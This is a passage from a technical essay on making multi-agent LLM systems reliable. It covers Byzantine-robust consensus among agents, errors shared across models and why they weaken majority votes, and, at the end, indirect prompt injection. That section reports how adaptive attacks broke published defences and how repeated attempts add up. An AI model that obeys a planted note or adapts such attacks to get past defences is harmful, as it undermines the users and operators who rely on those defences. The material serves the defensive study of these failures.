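| Cases covered | Every possible case | Ten questions per task, chosen because the stronger model does better on them |

The "Byzantine" agents in the test with stated confidence were often right. The honest agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and the six others on GPT-3.5-turbo, and all seven got the same prompt asking for an honest assessment. On the mathematics questions, when every agent could see all the others, an average of 4.9 of the seven initial answers (70%) were correct. At most one of those came from the honest agent, so on average at least 3.9 of the six "Byzantine" agents were right before any exchange. On questions about whether a request was safe to answer, far fewer initial answers were correct, and the group was right only 30% of the time.

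The perfect scores come from a second method, in which a small classifier uses a model's internal activations to predict whether the model's answer is correct. In these tests exactly one agent in seven was right at the start, and the classifier's scores let the system find that agent's answer. The classifier works much like a verifier, and a single correct answer is enough if a verifier can recognise it. In separate tests, the classifiers for the two models were right 84% to 95% of the time.

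The agents also did not have to agree. In a star-shaped network with a faulty agent at the centre, the group's answer was right every time, yet only two of the seven agents held it at the end. With six Byzantine agents out of seven, agreement in the classical sense would be trivial, because it is required only among honest agents and there would be only one.

A real Byzantine agent could lie about its confidence. Suppose three honest agents give the right answer with confidence 0.9, and a traitor gives a wrong one with confidence 1. Each honest agent sees a more confident neighbour and adopts the traitor's answer. Four agents with one traitor satisfy the 3f + 1 bound, so this method can fail even where a classical protocol would work. Reading the activations makes lying harder, but only if a trusted party runs all the models, because an attacker who controls the machine could supply false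 activations.

### Letting the receiver judge

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested the confidence method against traitors who always claim a confidence of 1. They compared it with their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, in which the receiver of an answer judges it and ignores the sender's confidence. Each round has four steps:

1. Every agent sends its current answer to its neighbours.
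2. Each agent's own model scores the answers it receives, and its own answer, from 0 to 1.
3. A program discards up to F of the lowest-scoring neighbours, but only those that score below the agent's own answer.
4. The model reads the remaining answers with their scores and either revises its own answer or keeps it.

F is the largest number of unreliable neighbours that any agent may have, including both traitors and honest agents that make mistakes. The network must also be (F + 1)-robust, which means that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside that group.

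Under this condition, every agent keeps at least one neighbour after the filtering, and information from at least one agent can still reach all the others. Every answer that a reliable agent keeps also scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. A fully connected network of seven agents is 4-robust, so it meets the condition for F = 3. A Byzantine agreement protocol without signatures would need ten agents to tolerate three faults. Self-Anchored Consensus can work with seven because its guarantee is weaker. The guarantee concerns the scores that the models assign, and doesn't ensure that the answers are correct or that the agents agree.

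The main experiments used four strong honest agents, two weak honest ones and one traitor. The traitor sent an answer that a weak model had given to an unrelated question. The last test, on problems from the HMMT mathematics competition, had four strong agents and three traitors. In fully connected networks, the strong agents' accuracy changed as follows:

| Questions | Strong model | With reported confidence | With Self-Anchored Consensus |
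|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MATH problems | GPT-4o-mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT 2025 | GPT-5.6-sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

A single false confidence score was enough to make the first method fail, even though the Byzantine agent's answer was unrelated to the question. Self-Anchored Consensus prevented most of the damage, and the results were similar in networks with fewer connections.

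The comparison leaves out a simpler method, in which a trusted program takes a majority vote on the agents' first answers. In the HMMT test, all four honest agents answered every question correctly before they communicated, so this vote would have been right every time, by at least four votes to three. After six rounds of Self-Anchored Consensus, the majority was right 93.3% of the time. With seven agents, those six rounds also take 91 model calls per question, while the vote takes seven. Discussion is more useful when the strong agents are not already a reliable majority, or when weaker agents can learn from them. On MATH-500, for example, it raised the weak agents' accuracy from 42% to 55%.

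Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and discard them. They also tested only one kind of traitor, whose answers are easy to recognise as wrong. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested trimming, confidence weighting and Self-Anchored Consensus in debates against a persuasive attacker. All three gave only partial protection, with accuracy between 32% and 46%, compared with 69% without an attack.

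### Combining the scores of several judges

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system in which worker agents answer a question independently and separate evaluator agents score each answer on five criteria. A program combines the scores for each answer using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores, and selects the answer with the best combined score.

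In one example, eight honest evaluators were joined by a growing number of Byzantine ones, which gave full marks to a bad answer and zero to all the others. The system chose a correct answer with up to six Byzantine evaluators and the bad one with seven, even though honest evaluators were still in the majority. A geometric median stops a minority from moving the combined score arbitrarily far, but it doesn't guarantee that the best answer gets the highest score, especially when honest evaluators disagree. Honest evaluators also made mistakes. In this example, a wrong answer received a combined score of 83.0, while a correct one received only 55.6.

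Jo and Park's design needs only an honest majority. This doesn't conflict with the 3f + 1 bound either, because they assume signed messages and a known limit on delays. Their paper describes a protocol and its tests. It takes the properties of the geometric median from earlier work and doesn't prove anything new about the classical bounds.

### Certificates issued by a program

In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) built a system closer to a classical protocol. Each model produces a verdict on a claim, with its reasons and evidence. A reliable broadcast protocol delivers these to the other agents and ensures that honest agents never accept conflicting messages from the same sender. The system has at least 3f + 1 agents and certifies a result only with signatures from 2f + 1 of them. Otherwise it aborts, so, unlike the prompted groups, it has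 a defined outcome when the models don't agree.

The system certified a result for 72% of tasks when the Byzantine agents acted without seeing the honest agents' messages, and for 64% when they could read those messages first. Xu and colleagues also tested whether requiring similar reasons as well as matching verdicts would let the system certify more tasks. They proved that this stricter test can't certify more tasks without weakening the guarantee, because any result that passes it would also pass a test on verdicts alone.

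Enforcement moves some of the risk from the models to the program's rules. While auditing their own protocol, Xu and colleagues found that two traitors could get a minority verdict certified. Suppose eight honest agents split five to three in favour of "insufficient evidence", and two traitors vote "supported". The vote is tied at five each, and the published tie-breaking rule selects "supported". With f = 2, five votes are enough for a certificate, so the honest majority loses even though every signature is valid. A four-line code change now requires the winning verdict to lead by at least one vote, which reduced the share of certified tasks by at most two percentage points.

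As with PBFT, a valid certificate doesn't make a command safe. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a separate safety check before a command runs.

The reasons behind a verdict are hard to check when agents write them freely. Xu and colleagues tested attacks that kept the honest majority's verdict but corrupted the reasoning. They measured differences in meaning as angles between numerical representations of the texts. Typical attacks were 0.58 to 0.85 radians from the centre of the honest answers, but one honest answer in ten was more than 0.99 radians away. With a threshold that wrongly rejected 5% of honest answers, this method caught at most 8% of the attacks. A simpler comparison of the wording caught 38% to 80%. A stricter output format reduced the spread among honest answers about twentyfold, so the attacks were further from the centre than the honest answers.

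## Systematic bias shared across models

The filters and certificates in those experiments protect against agents that lie or break the protocol, but not when every agent follows the protocol and makes the same mistake. A shared-cause error is one that several copies make because they have training, evidence, prompts or tools in common. The five copies that all assume a database is junk because its name contains "old" make this kind of error.

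Neither the random nor the Byzantine fault model describes shared bias well. Suppose five copies of a model vote on each database, and all five misjudge the same 5% of databases. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong only about 3 times in 10 million. A Byzantine model allows faulty copies to fail together, but it caps their number at f, and here all five fail. It also assumes worse behaviour than it needs to, since none of these copies lies, sends conflicting votes or times its errors to cause harm, and they all vote correctly on the other 95% of databases. Only measurement can show how often honest copies err on the same cases.

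### Variance and bias

Averaging many of a model's answers to the same question reduces variance, the error that differs from answer to answer, but not bias, the error that all the answers share.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured both parts on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities such as the amount of coffee drunk at a conference. They counted errors in powers of ten, so an estimate of 1,000 for a true value of 100 has an error of 1. They split the error of answer k to question j into three parts:

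μ + cⱼ + uⱼₖ

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, cⱼ is the further error that all its answers to question j share, and uⱼₖ is what remains. Let A be the variance of cⱼ across questions and B the average variance of uⱼₖ. The mean of N independent answers then has an expected squared error of

μ² + A + B/N

A larger N shrinks only the last term. In the study's 2.5 million answers from 15 open models, A made up 90.6% of the variance for the median model. Teams of 30 therefore reduced error by a median of only 1.7% compared with a single answer. If the answers had also been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

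On any given question, one answer's deviation from the model's usual answer did not predict another's, so the samples were independent in the way averaging requires. Averaging worked as it should, but there was little random error to remove.

Three rounds of debate between the agents cut the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left A almost unchanged, so the agents agreed more without becoming much more accurate. Agents that revised their own answers without seeing anyone else's improved at least as much. Raising the temperature roughly quadrupled the spread but changed the team's error by only about 1%. The models were small, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and ran without extended reasoning, so the 90.6% share may not carry over to frontier models.

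### The effective number of votes

The same reasoning applies to yes-or-no votes. Let Xᵢ be 1 if copy i is wrong and 0 if it is right, and suppose each copy is wrong with probability p. Each Xᵢ has variance p(1 − p). If every pair of copies has an error correlation of ρ, each pair has covariance ρ · p(1 − p). The variance of the share of wrong votes adds up n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, and divides by n²:

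Var = [n · p(1 − p) + n(n − 1) · ρ · p(1 − p)] / n² = (p(1 − p)/n) · (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A panel of m independent copies would have a variance of p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes, the number of independent voters that would be as informative as the correlated panel:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so even a small correlation puts a limit on what extra copies can add.

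| Correlation ρ | 5 copies | 9 copies | 50 copies | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | 50 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.391 | 1.95 | 2.18 | 2.48 | 2.56 |
| 0.906 | 1.08 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The third row comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. The first five alone are worth 1.96. A second method, which doesn't assume that all pairs of judges are equally correlated, gave 2.16 for all nine.

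The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges kept their individual error patterns but voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Giving more weight to better judges barely helped. The established methods that Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct labels.

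All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where independent voting would have produced fewer than one such item. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, while those of nine independent judges of this quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* notes that a shared failure looks like a successful cross-check to someone monitoring the agents.

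Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. Still, the mistakes were skewed toward one label. On the items that all nine models missed, about half of the wrong labels were "contradiction", which was the correct label for only 16.5% of items.

### Why pairwise correlation does not fix joint failure

The effective number of votes describes how much the vote share varies. It does not determine how often the majority is wrong or how often every copy is wrong, because both depend on how the overlaps between pairs fit together. Consider two panels of three copies that each answer 100 questions:

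| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions each copy gets wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Questions each pair gets wrong together | 3 | 3 |
| Correlation of each pair | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Questions all three get wrong | 3 | 0 |
| Questions the majority gets wrong | 3 | 9 |

In panel A, all three pairs of models are wrong together on the same three questions. In panel B, each pair is wrong together on a different set of three questions. Every error rate and pairwise correlation is the same in both panels, but only panel A has questions that all three models get wrong, and panel B's majority is wrong three times as often as panel A's.

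Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that for three or more models, pairwise statistics can never determine how often all of them fail together. A simple model shows why this matters for large panels. With probability π, a case is so misleading that every copy gets it wrong. Otherwise, each copy errs independently with probability a. All n copies then fail together with probability

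π + (1 − π) · aⁿ

The second term vanishes as n grows, but π remains. Suppose every copy misjudges the same 5% of the databases that the company needs, and each copy independently misjudges 10% of the others. A single copy is wrong 14.5% of the time, and the error correlation is 0.31. A panel of five has a wrong majority 5.8% of the time, but adding more copies cannot bring this below 5%.

Chen looked for such a floor in the answers of 67 models from 21 providers to 330 maths questions. The Gaussian copula, a standard way of extrapolating from pairs to a whole panel, gives each model a hidden score that follows a bell curve. A model errs when its score falls below a cutoff, and the correlations between scores are set to match how often each pair errs together. Fitted to every pair, the copula predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.3% of questions, but they all failed on 17 questions,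 or 5.2%. In a simpler version with one common correlation, the gap between the predicted and actual rates was absent for two models and grew steadily with the size of the panel, as it would if every model got certain questions wrong.

Seventeen is a small number of questions, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. Shared misconceptions may not explain all 17, because a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail a question.

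Question format made a large difference. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions in two formats. At least one model got each question right in multiple-choice form, but every model failed the same 10 when they had to write their own answers. When there are only a few options, some model in a large pool is likely to guess the right one. A single lucky guess doesn't help a majority vote, and much of an agent's work has no list of options.

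The rate of total failure also limits every method that selects one of the models' answers. On the maths questions, no vote or selection program could have scored above 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%, and a program can improve on that only if it can tell which model is right. In a separate test with 15 models, a language model asked to assign each question to the most suitable model always chose the one that was best overall, so it gained nothing over using that model alone.

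### Programs written separately

Software engineers encountered this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several programmers or teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting each other, and a voter compares the outputs. Engineers hoped that separately written programs would fail independently.

In the classic 1986 test, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They ran the programs on a million random test cases and compared the outputs with those of a trusted reference program. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed about 700 times. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times,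 compared with about 126 if their failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, students at different universities made some of the same mistakes. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a line by finding the angle at one of them. More than one student tested for an angle of 0° and forgot that 180° also means a straight line. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) lists shared interpretations of ambiguous specifications among the causes of the coincident failures, but Knight and Leveson thought that none of the common faults came from ambiguity.

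By their counts, a panel of three programs that fails whenever at least two of them fail would have failed, on average, about 37 times in a million tests. That is 19 times less often than the average single program. If failures had been independent, the panel would have failed about once. Voting would still have been worthwhile, but anyone who assumed independence would have underestimated the panel's failure rate more than thirtyfold.

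Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson objected that some critics had described it inaccurately. The original paper covered one small application and did not conclude that the method never works. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Les Hatton later argued that multi-version systems can deliver useful gains even when their versions do not fail independently, a view that fits the 19-fold improvement.

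Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs can fail together when nobody has copied anyone. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose programs would fail on input x. Two programs by randomly chosen programmers both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

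P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Programs fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose half of all programs fail on each input in a certain 1%, and none fail on the rest. A randomly chosen program then fails on 0.5% of inputs on average. Two randomly chosen programs fail together on 0.25%, which is 100 times as often as independence predicts.

Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical program that fails twice in 10,000 runs. A designer who assumed that versions fail independently would use five versions to get below one failure in a billion, but would need 17. Adding versions can also make the result worse, because on an input that more than half of all programmers get wrong, a larger set of versions is more likely to have a wrong majority. In one of their examples, seven versions were better than any larger number.

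The same formula covers repeated samples from one language model, with θ(x) as the model's error rate on question x. This is why Fortuna and Bertalanič could find that samples were independent within each question but had a correlation of 0.906 across questions. Under this formula, ρ depends on the mix of questions as well as on the models, so a correlation measured on one benchmark may not apply to another.

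Kohli tried to separate difficulty from other shared causes by grouping the items according to how much the human annotators disagreed. Difficulty measured this way explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset, or 13.5% with finer groups. However, a sentence that is clear to people may still be hard for every model, so this result doesn't rule out Eckhardt and Lee's explanation.

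### Measurements across language models

Models from different companies might be expected to fail on different questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, checked this with two public leaderboards that record models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models that were both wrong had picked the same wrong answer:

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
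|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 12.7% |

Two models' errors matched more often when the models came from the same company or had the same architecture. They also matched more often when both models were accurate, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. A Google model and one from a different company, Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the team knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

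The random baseline is easy to exceed because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Two strangers answering the same questions would probably exceed it too. The figures show that models choose the same wrong answers, but not how much of this comes from common training data. Shared errors affect a panel's vote count the same way whatever their cause.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, measured how shared errors affect a majority vote. Fifteen models answered 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. The majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

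Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help because the models fail together, but that is only part of the explanation. The panel also gave equal votes to models that scored below 60%. The average model scored about 75%, so the vote did much better than a model picked at random. It did worse than the best model, but identifying the best model requires questions with known answers.

Some of the shared failures came from the questions rather than the models. All 15 models failed the same five questions. One referred to a resolution the models had not been given, and others depended on options such as "both" or "none". An agent can also lack the evidence it needs, and replacing the model wouldn't help in that case.

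Many companies use a second model to check the first rather than running a panel. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, it is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept false claims 10% of the time, and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.36. Both models accept the same false claim 4.2% of the time, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%, while keeping ρ at 0.36 and halving one model's error rate reduces it to 2.9%. A more accurate checker can therefore help more than one whose errors are less correlated with the other model's.

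Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations for pairs of models from the same family and from different families, using classifiers that read the models' internal activations. Shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% for same-family pairs to 8.9% for different-family pairs. With another type of classifier, it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The paper also gives a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The checker judges a claim and its opposite separately, such as "the company still needs this database" and "the company no longer needs this database". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. After correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this test caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their text answers. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, as they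 would with the "old" database.

### When diverse panels help

Mixing models works best when they are about equally accurate and fail on different questions. Chen compared three samples from the best model with one answer each from three different models of similar accuracy. The error correlation was 0.80 among the samples from the best model and 0.42 among the different models. The mixed panel was more accurate by 2.7 percentage points on average, and was more accurate in all 60 ways of splitting the samples. On maths questions, where the different models' errors were more correlated, it was more accurate by 2.0 points, a difference that was not statistically significant.

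Diversity did harm when models were not matched for accuracy. Chen formed all 455 possible panels of three from 15 models. On the harder benchmark, a panel's majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than its best member, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. Similarly, Fortuna and Bertalanič found that a mix of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than the average for teams that each used only one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model.

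The company that made a model is a rough guide to how differently it will behave from other models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead compares how models generate their answers, and reports that models that differ more in this way fail together less often. Different models can still read the same misleading document, but a designer can list which copies read it.

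Comparing the reasons behind the votes can also recover a correct answer that only a minority of agents gave. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that arranges the agents' reasoning as a tree and finds where it diverges. Another model then compares the next few steps of each branch and chooses the better supported one. This was about 3.2 points more accurate than majority voting on average. On school maths problems where the majority was wrong but a minority was right, it found the right answer 65% of the time. The method was only tested on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and it has no correct branch to choose when every agent makes the same mistake.

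### Voting thresholds for correlated errors

The company could also keep its panel and change the number of votes that a deletion needs. How much protection a stricter rule gives depends on the correlation. The following figures use the earlier example, in which each copy is wrong about 14.5% of the databases that the company needs:

| Votes needed out of five | Wrongful deletions, independent errors | Wrongful deletions, if 5% of cases mislead every copy |
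|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.20% | 5.04% |
| 5 | 0.006% | 5.00% |

Requiring unanimity among the copies makes wrongful deletions almost 400 times rarer when their errors are independent, but prevents fewer than one in seven when they share the error. In both cases, any single copy can block a useful deletion.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, worked out the best threshold when the two kinds of mistake have different costs. Their model uses hidden scores like those in Chen's calculation. If each copy is right with probability q, and the hidden scores have a correlation of r, the error of a majority vote can't fall below

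Φ(−Φ⁻¹(q) / √r)

however many copies vote, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For copies that are right 80% of the time and r = 0.6, the limit is about 14%, so even an infinitely large panel would remove less than a third of the error. The correlation r is not the ρ in the formula for effective votes, and is usually higher. On Chen's maths questions, for example, the average r was 0.78 and the average ρ was 0.53.

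Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that approved or rejected factual claims, maths solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. The average hidden correlation between different models was about 0.6. Repeated samples from the same model had a median correlation of 1.00, so a majority vote of three samples was hardly better than a single sample.

They used half of the items to choose thresholds and the other half to test them. The loss combined wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections, weighted by a range of relative costs:

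| How the threshold was chosen | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Costs taken into account, errors assumed independent | 52.50 |
| Costs and measured correlations taken into account | 50.77 |

Weighing the costs therefore accounted for about four fifths of the improvement, and a company can do most of that weighing without estimating correlations between models. Measuring the correlations added less, although it changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases. It can also show when unanimity is misleading. If models err together more often on bad proposals than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence for a proposal than approval by a smaller majority.

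The test items came from the same four benchmarks as the items used to choose the thresholds. A company would have to fit its threshold to its own past deletions and refit it after changing a model or a prompt. The fit also assumes that future cases resemble past ones, which fails if an attacker chooses the inputs.

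## Hostile inputs

An attacker who can write to the project folder can supply a case unlike any the company used to fit its voting threshold. A note planted there is an indirect prompt injection, which NIST, the US standards agency, also calls agent hijacking. In a direct injection, the instructions come through the chat.

Indirect attacks are the bigger problem for agents, because an agent can't do its job without reading other people's text. They also succeed more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones.

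A hostile input can also take effect long after the agent reads it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) gives the example of a document, retrieved during a routine web search, that corrupts an agent's long-term memory and changes its behaviour weeks later in an unrelated session. A copy that has shown no errors so far may therefore already be faulty.

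### Measured rates and chosen inputs

The model of independent random errors requires a fixed error probability p, but an attack's success rate depends on who is attacking and how hard they try. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of its coding agent, Claude Code. The testers ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded. A security researcher then designed an attack specifically for that system, and it worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample.

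If the 720 runs had been independent draws from the attacks the agent would meet in use, zero successes would put the true success rate below 0.42% with 95% confidence. Runs of the same scenario are hardly independent, so it is safer to count 72 draws, one per scenario, which gives a limit of about 4%. Either figure may fairly summarize the attacks in the test, but neither applies to attacks designed afterwards, and more runs of the same scenarios wouldn't change that.

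### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to ChatGPT users in October. Its safety update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), gives Sol a score of 97.13% against indirect injection and Luna 95.80%, according to 鲍 in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. At Sol's failure rate of 2.87%, by the formula, an attacker would have an even chance of success after 24 attempts and a 95% chance after 100.

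Published results for several attempts don't follow the formula closely. Superalign summarises Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, and *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarises those for the later Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's figures come from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which combines the company's own single-query tests with a test by the security firm Gray Swan that allowed 15 attempts.

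| Model | Success per attempt | Attempts | By the formula | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a desktop, no safeguards | About 18% | 200 | Practically 100% | Nearly 80% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | Near zero |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 15 | 44% | 27.0% (different test) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 15 | 3.1% | 8.5% (different test) |

The formula overestimates how often repeated attempts succeed against the two Claude models, probably because the scenarios differ in difficulty. If a fifth of the scenarios can't be broken and each attempt on the others succeeds 22.5% of the time, the average success rate is 18% for one attempt and 80% for 200, as with Claude Opus 4.6. When p varies between scenarios, the average success rate after k attempts is never higher than the formula gives for the average p, and is usually lower.

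This doesn't help a defender much, because a real attacker can pick a scenario that breaks, like the weakest of the 100 checks earlier, instead of attacking an average one. In the example, at least one of ten attempts succeeds in 74% of scenarios overall, but 92% of the time in a breakable one. Success also depends on the setting. Superalign reports that 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment all failed, while on the desktop the success rate after 200 attempts stayed above 50% even with safeguards.

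Learning pushes the other way. If pᵢ is the probability that attempt i succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed, the chance of success within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

Differences in difficulty make pᵢ fall, since a run of failures suggests a resistant target, but an attacker who learns from each failure makes it rise. The success rate of first attempts says little about which effect will be larger. Cisco tested attacks, mostly requests for harmful content, as single messages and as conversations over several turns. Single messages succeeded at similar rates against two models, 2.19% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% for GPT-5.4. With several turns, the rates rose to 11.16% and 24.68%. By the formula, a conversation was equivalent to about five independent single-message attempts against Claude and ten against GPT.

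In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built a benchmark in which an attacking model changes its approach each round based on the defending model's previous response. Attacks succeeded on the first turn only 0% to 1% of the time, so a single-turn test would make the defenders look nearly invulnerable.

Skill varies widely between attackers too. In a public contest that Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* records for November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages trying to break AI models by prompt injection or other means. About 2.8% of the messages succeeded, and the rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the hardest model to break to 11.4% for the easiest. Only 1,179 people ever succeeded, so a defender who uses 2.8% in the formula is averaging over many people who never succeeded and a few who succeeded repeatedly.

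An attacker can make many attempts without extra effort. If a thousand agents read one planted web page and each has a 0.21% chance of following its instructions, about two will follow them on average.

### Attacks designed for the defence

Developers have tried many defences besides training the model itself, and for a while several looked nearly perfect in published tests. Zhan, Fang and colleagues bypassed eight defences by adapting their attacks to each one, and the attacks succeeded more than half the time (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*).

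In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, broke 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are users' own attempts to get forbidden help from a model. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12 defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

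The team adapted known techniques to each defence and spent far more effort than the original evaluations had. An attack program proposed inputs, scored the results and used the scores to improve the next batch. More than 500 people also competed to break the defences by hand.

| How the defence works | Example | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that emphasise the user's real request | Spotlighting | Above 95%, against as little as 1% for a fixed set of attacks |
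| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96%, against 2% for a fixed set |
| A separate model that screens text | PIGuard | 71%, the lowest of the four screening models tested |
| A hidden test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | MELON | 76% without knowledge of the test, 95% with it |

Secret random choices, recommended earlier as a defense against an adversary, protect a system only if attacks that ignore the secret fail. Most such attacks succeeded against MELON.

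Some of these attackers had advantages that an outsider might lack, such as access to the screening model's confidence scores. Nasr and colleagues justify this by the standard security principle that a defence should hold against someone who knows its design. They also point out that passing a test doesn't show that a defence is robust. I.i.d. sampling would at least give a confidence interval, but when attackers adapt, a low attack success rate is evidence only about the attackers who tried.

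In 2025, people were still better than automated methods at attacking models. On a subset of cases, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors collectively broke every case. By July 2026 this had reversed in one comparison, reported in OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), where a model trained to attack other models broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios and human attackers broke it in 13%. OpenAI trains its newer models against such attacks, and the failure rate on its indirect tests fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra.

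Those tests use GPT-Red's attacks, and OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so their results may overstate its robustness. The Gray Swan test is a better guide because its 1,810 attacks came from public competitions. It showed about a threefold improvement, from 27.0% to 8.5%, compared with eighteenfold on the GPT-Red tests. But the Gray Swan attacks were a fixed set from earlier in the year, and nobody had adapted them to Astra.

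Training a model on more attacks does not necessarily make it safer. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* on a study from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. The researchers attacked the same small model with two automated tools, then retrained it separately on each tool's successful attacks. One tool found 7,132 and the other 4,282. At worst, new attacks hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the model trained on the smaller one in 11. The sample of tasks was small, and the researchers had picked tasks they knew to be weak, but the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of four comparisons.

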